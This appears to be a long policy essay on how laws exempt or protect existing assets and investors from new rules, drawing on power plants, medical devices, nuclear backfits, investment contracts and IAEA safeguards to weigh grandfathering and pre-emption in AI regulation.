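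Other researchers also found delayed closures, using different data. In *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues studied coal units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary, plants retired significantly later where the gap between the rules for old and new plants was larger.

Market conditions can still matter more than the exemption. *The Roles of Energy Markets and Environmental Regulation in Reducing Coal-Fired Plant* (Linn and McCormack, 2017) attributes nearly all coal plant retirements between 2005 and 2015 to electricity consumption and gas prices. An exemption can keep an old plant profitable for decades, but the plant can still close once gas becomes cheap enough.

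Researchers disagree more about whether the exemption made pollution worse than no law at all would have. An early study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of power equipment but didn't significantly affect total emissions. That is compatible with Heutel's result that emissions would have been far lower if the same rules had applied to all plants, because a grandfathered rule can be better than no rule and still achieve much less than it would without the exemption.

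### The case for and against sparing incumbents

Congress had practical reasons for the exemption. Adding a scrubber to an old plant usually costs more than building one into a new plant, and an owner who obeyed the law in 1960 could fairly complain about a new requirement in 1970. But the word "grandfathering" comes from American voting laws that set high barriers for Black citizens and exempted people, nearly all of them white, whose grandparents had been eligible to vote.

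In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued against grandfathering and similar relief in general. He thought investors should bear the risk of a new law much as they bear the risk of a new competitor, because otherwise they will invest too much in things the law may later restrict.

Suppose a plant costs $100 million and will earn $130 million, but there is an even chance that a later law will require $80 million of pollution equipment. Without an exemption, investors expect to lose $10 million on average, so nobody builds the plant. If they expect an exemption, the expected profit is $30 million and they build it, even though they know the law might pass.

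Kaplow's argument is weakest for plants whose owners could not have foreseen the law, since an exemption can't change a decision made in 1955. But the exemption does affect how investors expect future laws to treat them. High retrofit costs may justify a lighter requirement or a few extra years to comply, but they hardly justify an exemption with no end date. American nuclear regulators, for example, can order upgrades at existing reactors but usually have to show that the benefits justify the cost.

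The political defence of grandfathering is that the law might not have passed without the exemption. Harvey (2016) reported that Revesz himself described grandfathering as a way to "buy the support of existing sources". Suppose a bill with an exemption would prevent 40 units of harm and has a 90% chance of passing, while a bill without one would prevent 100 units. The first bill's expected benefit is 36 units, so the second is better only if its chance of passing is above 36%. The House passed its version of the 1970 Act 374 to 1 and the Senate passed its version 73 to 0, so the sponsors probably had votes to spare, though the exemption may have been one reason for those margins.

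Incumbents with an exemption have a reason to spend money defending it. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, calls grandfathering an invitation to rent-seeking, in which companies lobby for advantages instead of earning them. An end date would help, but the Cato Institute warns that legislators are often tempted to extend exemptions in return for political support. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules shows that such dates can move.

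In 1990 Congress found a better way to compensate incumbents when it created a market in sulphur dioxide permits that covered both old and new plants. Existing plants received free permits based largely on the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving these permits even after closing their plants, so they didn't need to keep an old boiler running to get them. Bialek and colleagues think the free permits probably didn't affect decisions about when to retire plants.

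### Medical devices and chains of similarity

American medical-device law let an exemption pass from old products to new ones. When Congress tightened the rules in May 1976, devices already on sale could stay on the market. A company could also sell a new device if it showed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one of them. This usually didn't require a clinical trial. The Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full one.

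The comparison device could have reached the market through a similarity review too. Each device therefore had to resemble only the one before it, and after enough steps the newest could differ greatly from anything sold in 1976. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the hip in 2010 after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

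Most devices that the FDA clears this way carry less risk than the hip implant, and one bad implant doesn't prove that the whole system failed. The system also makes small improvements easy, whereas the Clean Air Act could penalize them. But a regulator who lets exempt products change without losing their status should compare each new version with the original. Otherwise, small changes can add up to a product that no one has fully reviewed. The European Commission's lenient treatment of developers who modify their own exempt AI models carries this risk, though only until August 2027.

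### Which AI assets resemble power plants

An exemption does the most damage when the exempt asset lasts a long time and the owner can keep it useful without losing the exemption. AI assets differ widely in both respects.

| Asset | Typical life | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Months to a few years | Neither |
| Software built into an organisation's work | Often ten years or more | Power plant |
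| Published model weights | No natural end | Medical device that others copy |
| AI chips | About five or six years in company accounts | Power plant with a short life |
| Data-centre buildings and power supply | Decades | Power plant |

Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, are the least like power plants. On a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the median top-ranked model has held first place for only about seven weeks. A developer that kept an old model in service just to preserve its exemption would soon lose customers. Running the old model would also take up chips that a better one could use.

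However, losing the lead doesn't make a model safe. A model that can break into poorly defended networks in 2026 will probably still be able to break into some of them in 2028. Briefly exempting closed models from most duties, such as publishing a summary of training data, therefore does fairly little harm, but exempting them from security and incident reporting duties could do significant harm.

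Software built into an organisation's daily work is much more like a boiler. A hospital or public agency that has trained its staff on a system and connected it to its records will be reluctant to replace it, and even more reluctant if a replacement must meet new rules that don't apply to the old system.

Published weights last even longer, because anyone can copy them and no owner can retire them. The EPA could find every plant it wanted to sue, since power plants don't move and their owners file reports. A regulator has no comparable list of people who hold copies of a model. If a developer is exempt when it publishes the weights, imposing the duties two years later will do little about the copies, so even a temporary exemption can have permanent effects.

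The effect of exempting existing chips is harder to judge. Suppose a law requires every new AI chip to carry a device that reports how it is used, but exempts existing chips. If total computing capacity doubles every year, the exempt chips would make up only an eighth of it after three years, even if owners keep all of them. Old power plants never lost importance so quickly. But a small share can still be enough for a dangerous project. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 exempt chips could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

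The data centre is the closest match. If a law gave inspectors access to new data centres but exempted existing ones until a "major modification", owners would fill the exempt buildings with new chips and call it routine replacement. With a limit like the EPA's 20%, an owner could replace nearly a fifth of the equipment every year, which is about as fast as chips normally wear out. The building would stay exempt for decades while everything inside it was replaced. Lawyers would have to argue about whether a chip twice as fast as the old one does the same job.

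Legislators could avoid that argument by following the 1990 permit scheme. They could require the same inspections at old and new sites, and pay the owners of existing data centres a fixed sum towards the cost, based on the capacity installed before the law passed. These owners would receive the money whether they kept the old equipment, upgraded it or closed the site.

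## Whether governments can bind their successors

A data centre owner who accepts a promise about future rules, such as a fixed payment or an exemption, has to rely on people who are not yet in office. An ordinary legislature can repeal whatever an earlier one enacted, even a law that claims to be permanent. A government can still sign a contract, restrict its own agencies or bar lower levels of government from acting. Such promises usually determine who pays for a stricter rule or who has to justify it, and seldom forbid one altogether.

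### Why a statute cannot protect itself

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that forbids any new audit duty for AI developers before 2035, and a later Congress imposes one in 2030. A judge would apply the 2030 law because it is the later of two conflicting statutes from the same body, even if the 2027 law had required a two-thirds majority for any change. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next. British judges went further in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), where they refused to let an earlier Act control even the form of a later one. A constitution can bind later legislatures because they usually can't amend it by themselves.

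The FRONTIER Act contains a mild attempt at entrenchment, which means writing a law so that it is hard to change. Under the July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground, and no other law would count as permission to do so "unless such provision expressly refers to this section". A developer could sue over any restriction imposed in another way.

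A clause requiring any later law that tightens the rules to say so expressly would bind officials, but not a later Congress. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a similar requirement in an 1871 statute and said that a later Congress can override it by implication. The clause could still matter when a later law is vague. If Congress let the Department of Energy close "dangerous computing facilities" in 2029 without mentioning frontier models, a court would probably read the new power as leaving them out, which would give developers a little protection from careless drafting.

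Some scholars think legislatures should have more power to bind their successors. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that the ban on entrenchment has no good justification, since legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money. The obvious objection is that a majority about to lose power would use entrenchment to keep its policies in place. If entrenchment were allowed, a majority in Congress that lost the November 2026 election could pass a law that December forbidding its successors to regulate AI.

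In practice, American statutes are hard to repeal even without a special clause to protect them. Trahan and Obernolte wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress". Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and at least 259 in the House, 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If a promise to AI companies were already law, a Democratic majority that disliked it might be unable to repeal it.

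An end date reverses this advantage. If a promise lapses after three years unless Congress renews it, 41 senators can usually block the renewal. The June discussion draft included a time limit, which the FRONTIER Act dropped. That limit would therefore have mattered more than any clause forbidding repeal.

### Paying for a broken promise

A government can also promise to pay if it changes the rules. The leading American case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), came out of a banking crisis.

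In the early 1980s many American savings banks were insolvent, and the federal insurance fund couldn't afford to pay all their depositors, so regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones. In 1981 Glendale Federal, a bank with a net worth of $277 million, took over one whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. Under ordinary accounting, the merged bank would have started out insolvent by about $457 million. The regulators agreed that it could count the $734 million gap as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and write it off over 40 years.

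Congress tightened the capital rules in 1989 and stopped savings banks from relying on most of this goodwill. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the case, while Glendale survived by raising private money. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

In United States v. Winstar Corp. (1996), no bank won the right to keep using the old rules. American courts assume that a government has not given up its power to legislate unless a contract says so unmistakably. Justice David Souter's lead opinion found that this presumption did not block the banks' claims, because it read the agreements as promises to cover the banks' losses if the rules changed. Congress could apply the stricter 1989 law to every bank, but the government had to pay those it had promised to protect. Souter also rejected the government's argument that a contractor can't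 sue over a general law, because the 1989 law so heavily affected the government's own contracts.

The amount of damages was much harder to settle than the principle. A trial court awarded Glendale about $909 million in 1999, but after appeals Glendale received only about $381 million, for the costs it had incurred in relying on the agreement.

The same question would arise over verification hardware. If the regulator stopped accepting the $100 million device from the earlier example after two years, compensation would be $40 million if it covered only unrecovered costs, and $90 million if it covered everything the owner had expected to save in the remaining three years. If the contract named the formula, both sides would avoid years of argument, and the regulator would know in advance how much it would cost to stop accepting the device.

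A company needs a contract to hold a later government to a promise, and an official with the authority to make that contract must have signed it. Courts usually presume that a statute sets policy and doesn't give anyone a contractual right to its continuation. Some promises fail even when a legislature puts them in a formal charter. In 1867 Mississippi sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, and it banned lotteries soon afterwards. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court held that a state cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals, so the company lost its business and had no claim. If a state promised an AI developer ten years without safety inspections and then required them, the developer might have no claim either.

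### Legitimate expectations in the EU

EU law can protect what an authority has led a company to expect, even without a contract. The company must show that an authorised source gave it precise, unconditional and lawful assurances, and that a prudent business would have relied on them. Even then, an overriding public interest can justify changing the rules.

A Dutch dairy farmer named Mulder won a case on this ground in 1988. He had accepted a payment under a European scheme to stop selling milk for five years. While he was out of the market, the European Community introduced milk quotas based on how much each farmer had recently sold, so he received none. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to expect that joining the scheme would not itself lead to a restriction on him. Lawmakers then gave such farmers quotas of 60% of their old production, and the court struck down that limit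 too. In 1992 it awarded damages, but only for the period when the farmers had no quota at all.

Mulder still had to accept quotas like everyone else, so he didn't win a right to the old milk market. Companies that object to a general tightening of the rules usually lose. The court has repeatedly held that traders can't expect a situation to last when the authorities have discretion to change it. In 2021 it accepted that EU law did not prevent Italy from reducing subsidies it had already granted to solar plants, because a careful investor could have foreseen that the scheme might change.

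This leaves AI companies with little protection against later versions of the AI Act. The Act explicitly allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold, so a developer could hardly claim to be surprised if it did. A challenge would probably also fail if lawmakers ended the exemption for old recruitment software in 2029 and gave companies two years to comply. Companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems would have had no better claim when lawmakers postponed it.

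Individual assurances are stronger. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a price-fixing cartel case, the Court of Justice held that companies must expect the Commission to raise fines. But it also held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A developer that has followed the Commission's guidelines on modified models could use this argument if the Commission treated it differently from its competitors, but not to stop the Commission from rewriting the guidelines for everyone.

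### Freezing the law or compensating for its change

Oil and mining companies often negotiate directly with the government of the country where they invest. They can't move a mine once they have built it, so they ask for a stabilisation clause, a term in the investment contract that protects them from later changes in the law. These clauses take two main forms.

A freezing clause applies the law as it stood when the agreement was signed for the life of the project. An economic equilibrium clause lets new laws apply but obliges the government to restore the investor's financial position, for example by cutting its taxes or paying compensation. Suppose a government requires a new inspection system that would cost a foreign-owned data centre $40 million. The owner can refuse to install it under a freezing clause, but must install it under an equilibrium clause, with the government bearing the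 $40 million.

The equilibrium clause is clearly better for enforcement, but a poor country may be unable to afford the rule changes it allows. If ten data centres have the same clause, the inspection rule costs the treasury $400 million, and the government may decide to keep the old rule. Andrea Shemberg's *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (2008), a study for the International Finance Corporation and the United Nations, examined nearly 90 contracts and model contracts. Clauses that sheltered investors from new social and environmental laws were much more common outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments that most need the investment seem to concede the most, and AI companies looking for cheap land and electricity may find governments equally willing.

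Investors can accept an exception for safety. The companies behind an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey had equilibrium clauses in their agreements with all three countries. After criticism from Amnesty International, they promised in 2003 not to use the clauses against laws that human-rights, health, safety or environmental treaties required. A similar exception for AI could leave the investor to pay for any measure that an international AI safety agreement later requires. It would have little effect until such an agreement exists, so it should also cover some domestic safety laws named in the contract.

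### The nuclear backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made reactor owners a qualified promise about backfits in its own regulations. A backfit is a change to an existing plant, or to the procedures for running it, that results from a new rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. Because new interpretations count, the NRC can't avoid the promise by reading an unchanged rule more strictly.

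Under the backfit rule, section 50.109 of the commission's regulations, the NRC must show that a backfit would substantially increase the protection of the public and that this gain justifies the cost. A small improvement therefore fails even if it is cheap. The NRC has to consider how much the change would reduce the risk of an accident, what installation and lost operating time would cost, and whether making the plant more complicated might create new dangers.

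The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and separately allows it to demand more than that. The version of the rule that the commission adopted in 1985 didn't make clear whether the cost test applied to both. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987. The court held that the NRC may not weigh costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may weigh them when it demands safety beyond that level.

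The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 with three exceptions. The commission needs no cost-benefit case to make a plant comply with existing requirements, to ensure adequate protection, or to redefine what level of protection is adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing among other things that the commission had never defined adequate protection and could still consider costs when judging what was adequate. In 1989 the same court upheld the new rule, holding that the commission could judge adequacy case by case as long as it did not consider costs.

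The exceptions keep the promise from protecting a dangerous plant, but the regulator and the owner can disagree about whether one applies. In 2015 NRC staff told Exelon that valves at two of its plants didn't comply with existing requirements, a finding that would have avoided the cost test. Exelon replied that the NRC had approved the arrangement years earlier and the staff had changed their minds. The agency's senior management agreed with Exelon in 2016.

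After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. It treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so owners couldn't use the promise to block the order on cost grounds. The staff also recommended requiring filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent certain reactors in an accident. Their numerical estimates alone didn't justify the expense, so they relied partly on benefits that were hard to quantify. The commission abandoned the plan to require the filters in 2015, partly because of the same promise.

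A backfit rule would be harder to apply to AI because the risks are harder to estimate. Suppose a new control costs a developer $8 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. If that chance is one in 1,000 a year, the control prevents $10 million of expected damage a year and passes the test. If the chance is one in 10,000, it prevents only $1 million and fails. Nuclear engineers can estimate such figures from decades of data on pumps and valves, although their estimates for severe accidents are still rough. Nobody can estimate them for a frontier model with much confidence, so whoever has the burden of proof will often lose.

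The backfit rule puts that burden on the regulator. An AI law could copy the cost test for paperwork and modest improvements but shift the burden to the developer once an evaluator has found a capability above an agreed danger level. The NRC doesn't treat reporting requirements as backfits, so it can ask nuclear plant owners for new information without first showing a substantial safety gain. An AI law could copy this exemption too, because without it a regulator might need evidence of a danger before it was allowed to look for one.

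### Fixed burdens for landowners

Wildlife officials made a more generous promise to American landowners. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill or harm a protected animal, which can include destroying its habitat. Since 1982, landowners have been able to get permits to do some harm in return for a conservation plan, such as leaving part of a forest unlogged. But few applied, and officials approved only 14 plans in the first ten years. Landowners complained that the government could demand more later.

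In 1994 Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt announced the "No Surprises" policy, which became a formal regulation in 1998. If a landowner carries out the conservation plan properly, officials cannot demand more land, water or money without the landowner's consent, even if the protected species turns out to need more. The promise lasts as long as the permit, which can be 50 years or longer.

The regulation distinguishes changes that the parties can anticipate from those they can't. A plan for a dry forest should say what the landowner will do after a fire, and the landowner has to do it. If an unexpected new disease appears, officials may adjust how the landowner manages the land already set aside, but the government is responsible for anything beyond that.

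Suppose a timber company sets aside 10,000 acres for an owl, and 15 years later biologists discover that the owl needs 14,000. Officials can't order the company to add the other 4,000 acres. They can ask it to do so voluntarily, or they can buy the land, which would cost $12 million at, say, $3,000 an acre. But the promise came without a dedicated fund, and if the company declines and Congress refuses the money, the owl is left with less land than it needs.

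More than 200 plans were in force by late 1997. It's hard to say how much of the increase came from the promise, because Babbitt was also promoting the plans in other ways and officials were listing more species. Ecologists led by Peter Kareiva examined 43 plans in 1999 and found that only about half clearly described how to monitor the results. This is a serious weakness because the promise relies on the government to notice unforeseen needs and pay for them.

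Environmental groups challenged the policy for years. The agencies responded partly by making clear in 2004 that they can revoke a permit if it would threaten the species' survival and nobody has fixed the problem in time. A federal court upheld the rules in 2007. So even this promise has a limit, although the threshold is much higher than under the backfit rule.

Some of the cost of AI oversight could be divided in the same way. A developer might agree to pay for six inspectors for five years, with the government paying for any others it later finds necessary. This would fix the developer's bill without limiting the number of inspectors. But the government can't buy a substitute for access to the model, as it can buy another piece of forest, because the danger may be inside that particular model. An AI agreement should therefore fix the developer's share of the cost and require it to admit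 the extra inspectors.

### Pre-emption of state AI laws

Congress can't bind a later Congress, but it can promise developers that, until it changes the law, no state will impose stricter requirements than the federal government does. It can do this because, under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law.

By early December 2026 Congress had not made this promise. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

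In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act on a framework that said states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for others' illegal use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and would still decide where companies may build data centres. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, sought comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

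None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That seems right about the executive order, since a president can't override state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. But pressure can affect state legislation before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier models died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

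The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, with three sponsors from each party. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Nobody yet knows whether the new House will consider the ceiling in the July text or the floor in Trahan's November outline.

New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and California's generally gives them 15 days. Suppose a federal law set the deadline at 15 days. If that were a ceiling on how strict states could be, New York would lose its shorter deadline. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, and a developer that operates nationally would probably prepare every report within 72 hours. A floor would therefore still produce something close to a national standard, set by the strictest state. Somebody would also have to decide which law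 is more protective when one state requires a quick report and another requires a detailed one.

Industry's best argument is that state laws can conflict as well as multiply. Keith reports that at a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so. He said such conflicts hurt small businesses most. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from assumed faster AI adoption. The estimate is of very little use in assessing the FRONTIER Act, which would pre-empt state rules in only three areas and leave most of the 131 laws alone.

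Opponents worry about the period before federal enforcement works. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that pre-emption under the July bill would begin at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Meanwhile, states could be unable to enforce their own audit duties, so a developer might have no outside auditor. Congress could fix this fairly easily by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement is operating.

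ARI also fears that courts will apply the clause to ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The text partly supports this reading. It defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size, and its section on incident reports mentions "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. Suppose Ohio required the makers of diagnostic software to report dangerous errors. A small company could argue that federal law blocks the state's rule, even though its model is far below 10^26 operations and it has no federal duty to report. Ohio could reply, citing the headings, that the clause is about frontier AI. General laws that don't single out AI developers would survive either way.

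Even supporters describe the clause differently. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, mentions only new state laws, while the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as targeting existing ones. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed the June draft warned that technology companies would use its freeze to challenge state measures in court. The wording is loose enough that companies probably would do so.

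Much of the disagreement is about how much pre-emption of state law to accept in exchange for federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but concludes that its sweeping pre-emption makes it harmful overall. The narrower July version won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, praised its pre-emption and auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts could then resolve direct conflicts case by case.

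The effect on enforcement also depends on who may enforce the federal rules. The July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and seek the federal penalties. States could no longer set stricter duties, but they could still help detect breaches. If 20 well-staffed states opted in, a moderate federal rule might be better enforced than a demanding rule that applied in only three states.

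### How firm company pledges are

Companies' promises about their own conduct are easier to withdraw than any of these. Since the White House accord has no legal force, nobody can sue a company that stops using an outside auditor. Signing it also gave companies no right to object if Congress later makes the same measures compulsory or adds to them.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how quickly a pledge can change when the company that made it needs no one's permission to rewrite it. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, a new version dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

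The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. But that risk already existed in 2023, and the pledge was supposed to apply despite it. If a company drops a promise when keeping it would hurt its business, regulators have little reason to offer anything permanent in return.

Companies can also go beyond what they have promised. Later the same year, Anthropic let in METR's evaluators, though no law required it to. So a company that weakens one pledge isn't necessarily loosening everything, and its generous offers may not last.

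A law can make a company follow its own policy. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore fine a developer that secretly ignores its framework, but not one that openly weakens it while still meeting the law's other requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could still abandon a voluntary pledge to pause, but it couldn't weaken its framework below the federal minimum.

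The table compares the promises by what they let a government or company do later.

| Form of promise | Who can give it | Remedy if broken | Room left to tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute that forbids stricter rules | A legislature | None against a later legislature | Full, by passing a new statute |
| Contract to cover losses from new rules | An official with legal authority | Damages | Full, at a price |
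| Assurance protected by EU law | An EU institution or national authority | A court can annul the measure and sometimes award damages | Wide for general rules, narrower against someone who relied on a precise assurance |
| Freezing clause | A host government | Usually compensation through arbitration | Little for that project, full for others |
| Economic equilibrium clause | A host government | Renegotiation or compensation | Full, at a price |
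| Backfit rule | A regulator | A court can set the demand aside | Full for adequate protection; otherwise the gain must be substantial and justify the cost |
| No Surprises | The agency that issues the permit | The landowner can challenge extra demands | Mostly at the government's expense, with revocation as a last resort |
| Pre-emption with a ceiling | Congress | Courts refuse to enforce stricter state laws | None for states in the areas covered, full for Congress |
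| Pre-emption with a floor | Congress | Courts refuse to enforce weaker state laws | Full for states and Congress |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Criticism | Full for companies, Congress and regulators within their powers |
| Company safety policy | The company | Criticism, or a fine where a law requires compliance | Full, but the company can also loosen it down to any legal minimum |

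## Nuclear inspections and the assurance of no new obligations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. Its inspections have become much more thorough since the 1970s, yet in 2014 it assured its members that its newest approach gave them no new obligations. This assurance is the closest precedent for a promise not to tighten AI inspections, because the inspectors had to keep up with changing technology in states that could refuse to cooperate.

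### The agreement of 1972

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state concludes its own safeguards agreement with the agency. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model for these agreements in 1970 and 1971, and the agency published it in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on it are called comprehensive because they cover all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, not just particular reactors.

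A state with a comprehensive agreement keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, reports them to the IAEA, and lets inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. The agency has a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material. Rockwood writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the drafters rejected one state's proposal to limit inspectors to reported material.

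For about 20 years, IAEA inspectors checked declared material at declared sites, one facility at a time, and didn't look for material elsewhere. In the late 1980s the agency wrote detailed criteria for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. Two states with the same kind of reactor and the same fuel could therefore expect much the same inspections, whatever else the agency knew about them.

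### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had visited regularly. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors first clarified what existing agreements allowed. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the agency could ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards, whether or not a state had declared it.

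The limits of this power became clear a year later in North Korea. The agency's checks there had raised doubts about whether the country had declared all its plutonium, and the Board called access to further sites "essential and urgent". North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The inspectors had used their existing powers to find signs of a breach, but they couldn't enter the sites where they might have confirmed it.

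At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen safeguards and sorted the proposed measures by whether they needed new legal authority. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (GOV/2013/38, 2013) lists environmental sampling and satellite imagery among the measures that existing agreements already permitted. The measures that needed new authority went into a model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997 and which applies only to states that agree to it.

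The protocol gives the agency information about and access to the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also collect samples away from declared locations and visit factories that make sensitive equipment.

| Stage | What it added | Did each state have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement, 1972 | Accounts, reports and inspections covering all nuclear material | Yes |
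| Board decisions and new measures, 1991–1995 | A search for undeclared material, with environmental samples and satellite images | Mostly no |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Wider information and access beyond declared sites | Yes |
| State-level approaches, from 2001 | Inspections planned around everything the agency knows about a state | Not to the approach itself |

By 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and another 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That should bring the total to at least 146.

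The protocol also affects what the agency can conclude. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude that the state's declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol, the agency can eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It had reached that conclusion for 75 states by June 2026 and was still evaluating 63 others.

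A state that agrees to the protocol may later change its mind. Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016, as part of its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, and stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's instructions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in 2017, which Iran has not joined, addresses this problem with a non-regression clause that requires non-nuclear members to keep at least the safeguards obligations they had when that treaty took effect.

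### Planning inspections for the whole state

The IAEA calls its newest approach the state-level concept. Its staff start by working out every technically plausible way a particular state could obtain material for a bomb, instead of starting with a list of facilities. They then decide which steps inspectors most need to be able to detect.

A state with one reactor and no other nuclear facilities could remove spent fuel from the reactor and extract plutonium at a hidden plant. Inspectors should still count the fuel, but they should also look for signs of such a plant. They might take samples at the state's research institutes and read what its scientists have published about plutonium chemistry.

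The IAEA adjusts each plan to six "state-specific factors", including the state's nuclear capabilities, how well it cooperates, and the agency's past experience there. By 2013 the agency was using individual plans for 53 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion.

The approach can mean fewer inspections. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the IAEA is confident that the state has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, it can inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times. This gives states something in return for accepting more intrusive access, which may be one reason the early plans caused little controversy.

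### Russia's objections and the 2014 assurance

Russia began to object strongly in 2012, which was surprising because it had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement itself. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, links the change to a speech that July in which President Vladimir Putin told his ambassadors to defend Russian interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats also knew that former staff of American government laboratories and agencies had done much to shape the IAEA's reforms.

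Some of the objections had wider support. Under the old criteria, a state could predict most of its inspections from its list of facilities. Under the new approach, the IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, would use more judgement and more outside information, including what one government said about another. Members feared political bias and complained that the Secretariat was going ahead without the approval of the Board or the General Conference, in which every member has a vote. The agency had also changed the name of its approach several times, and some governments weren't sure whether the names meant the same thing.

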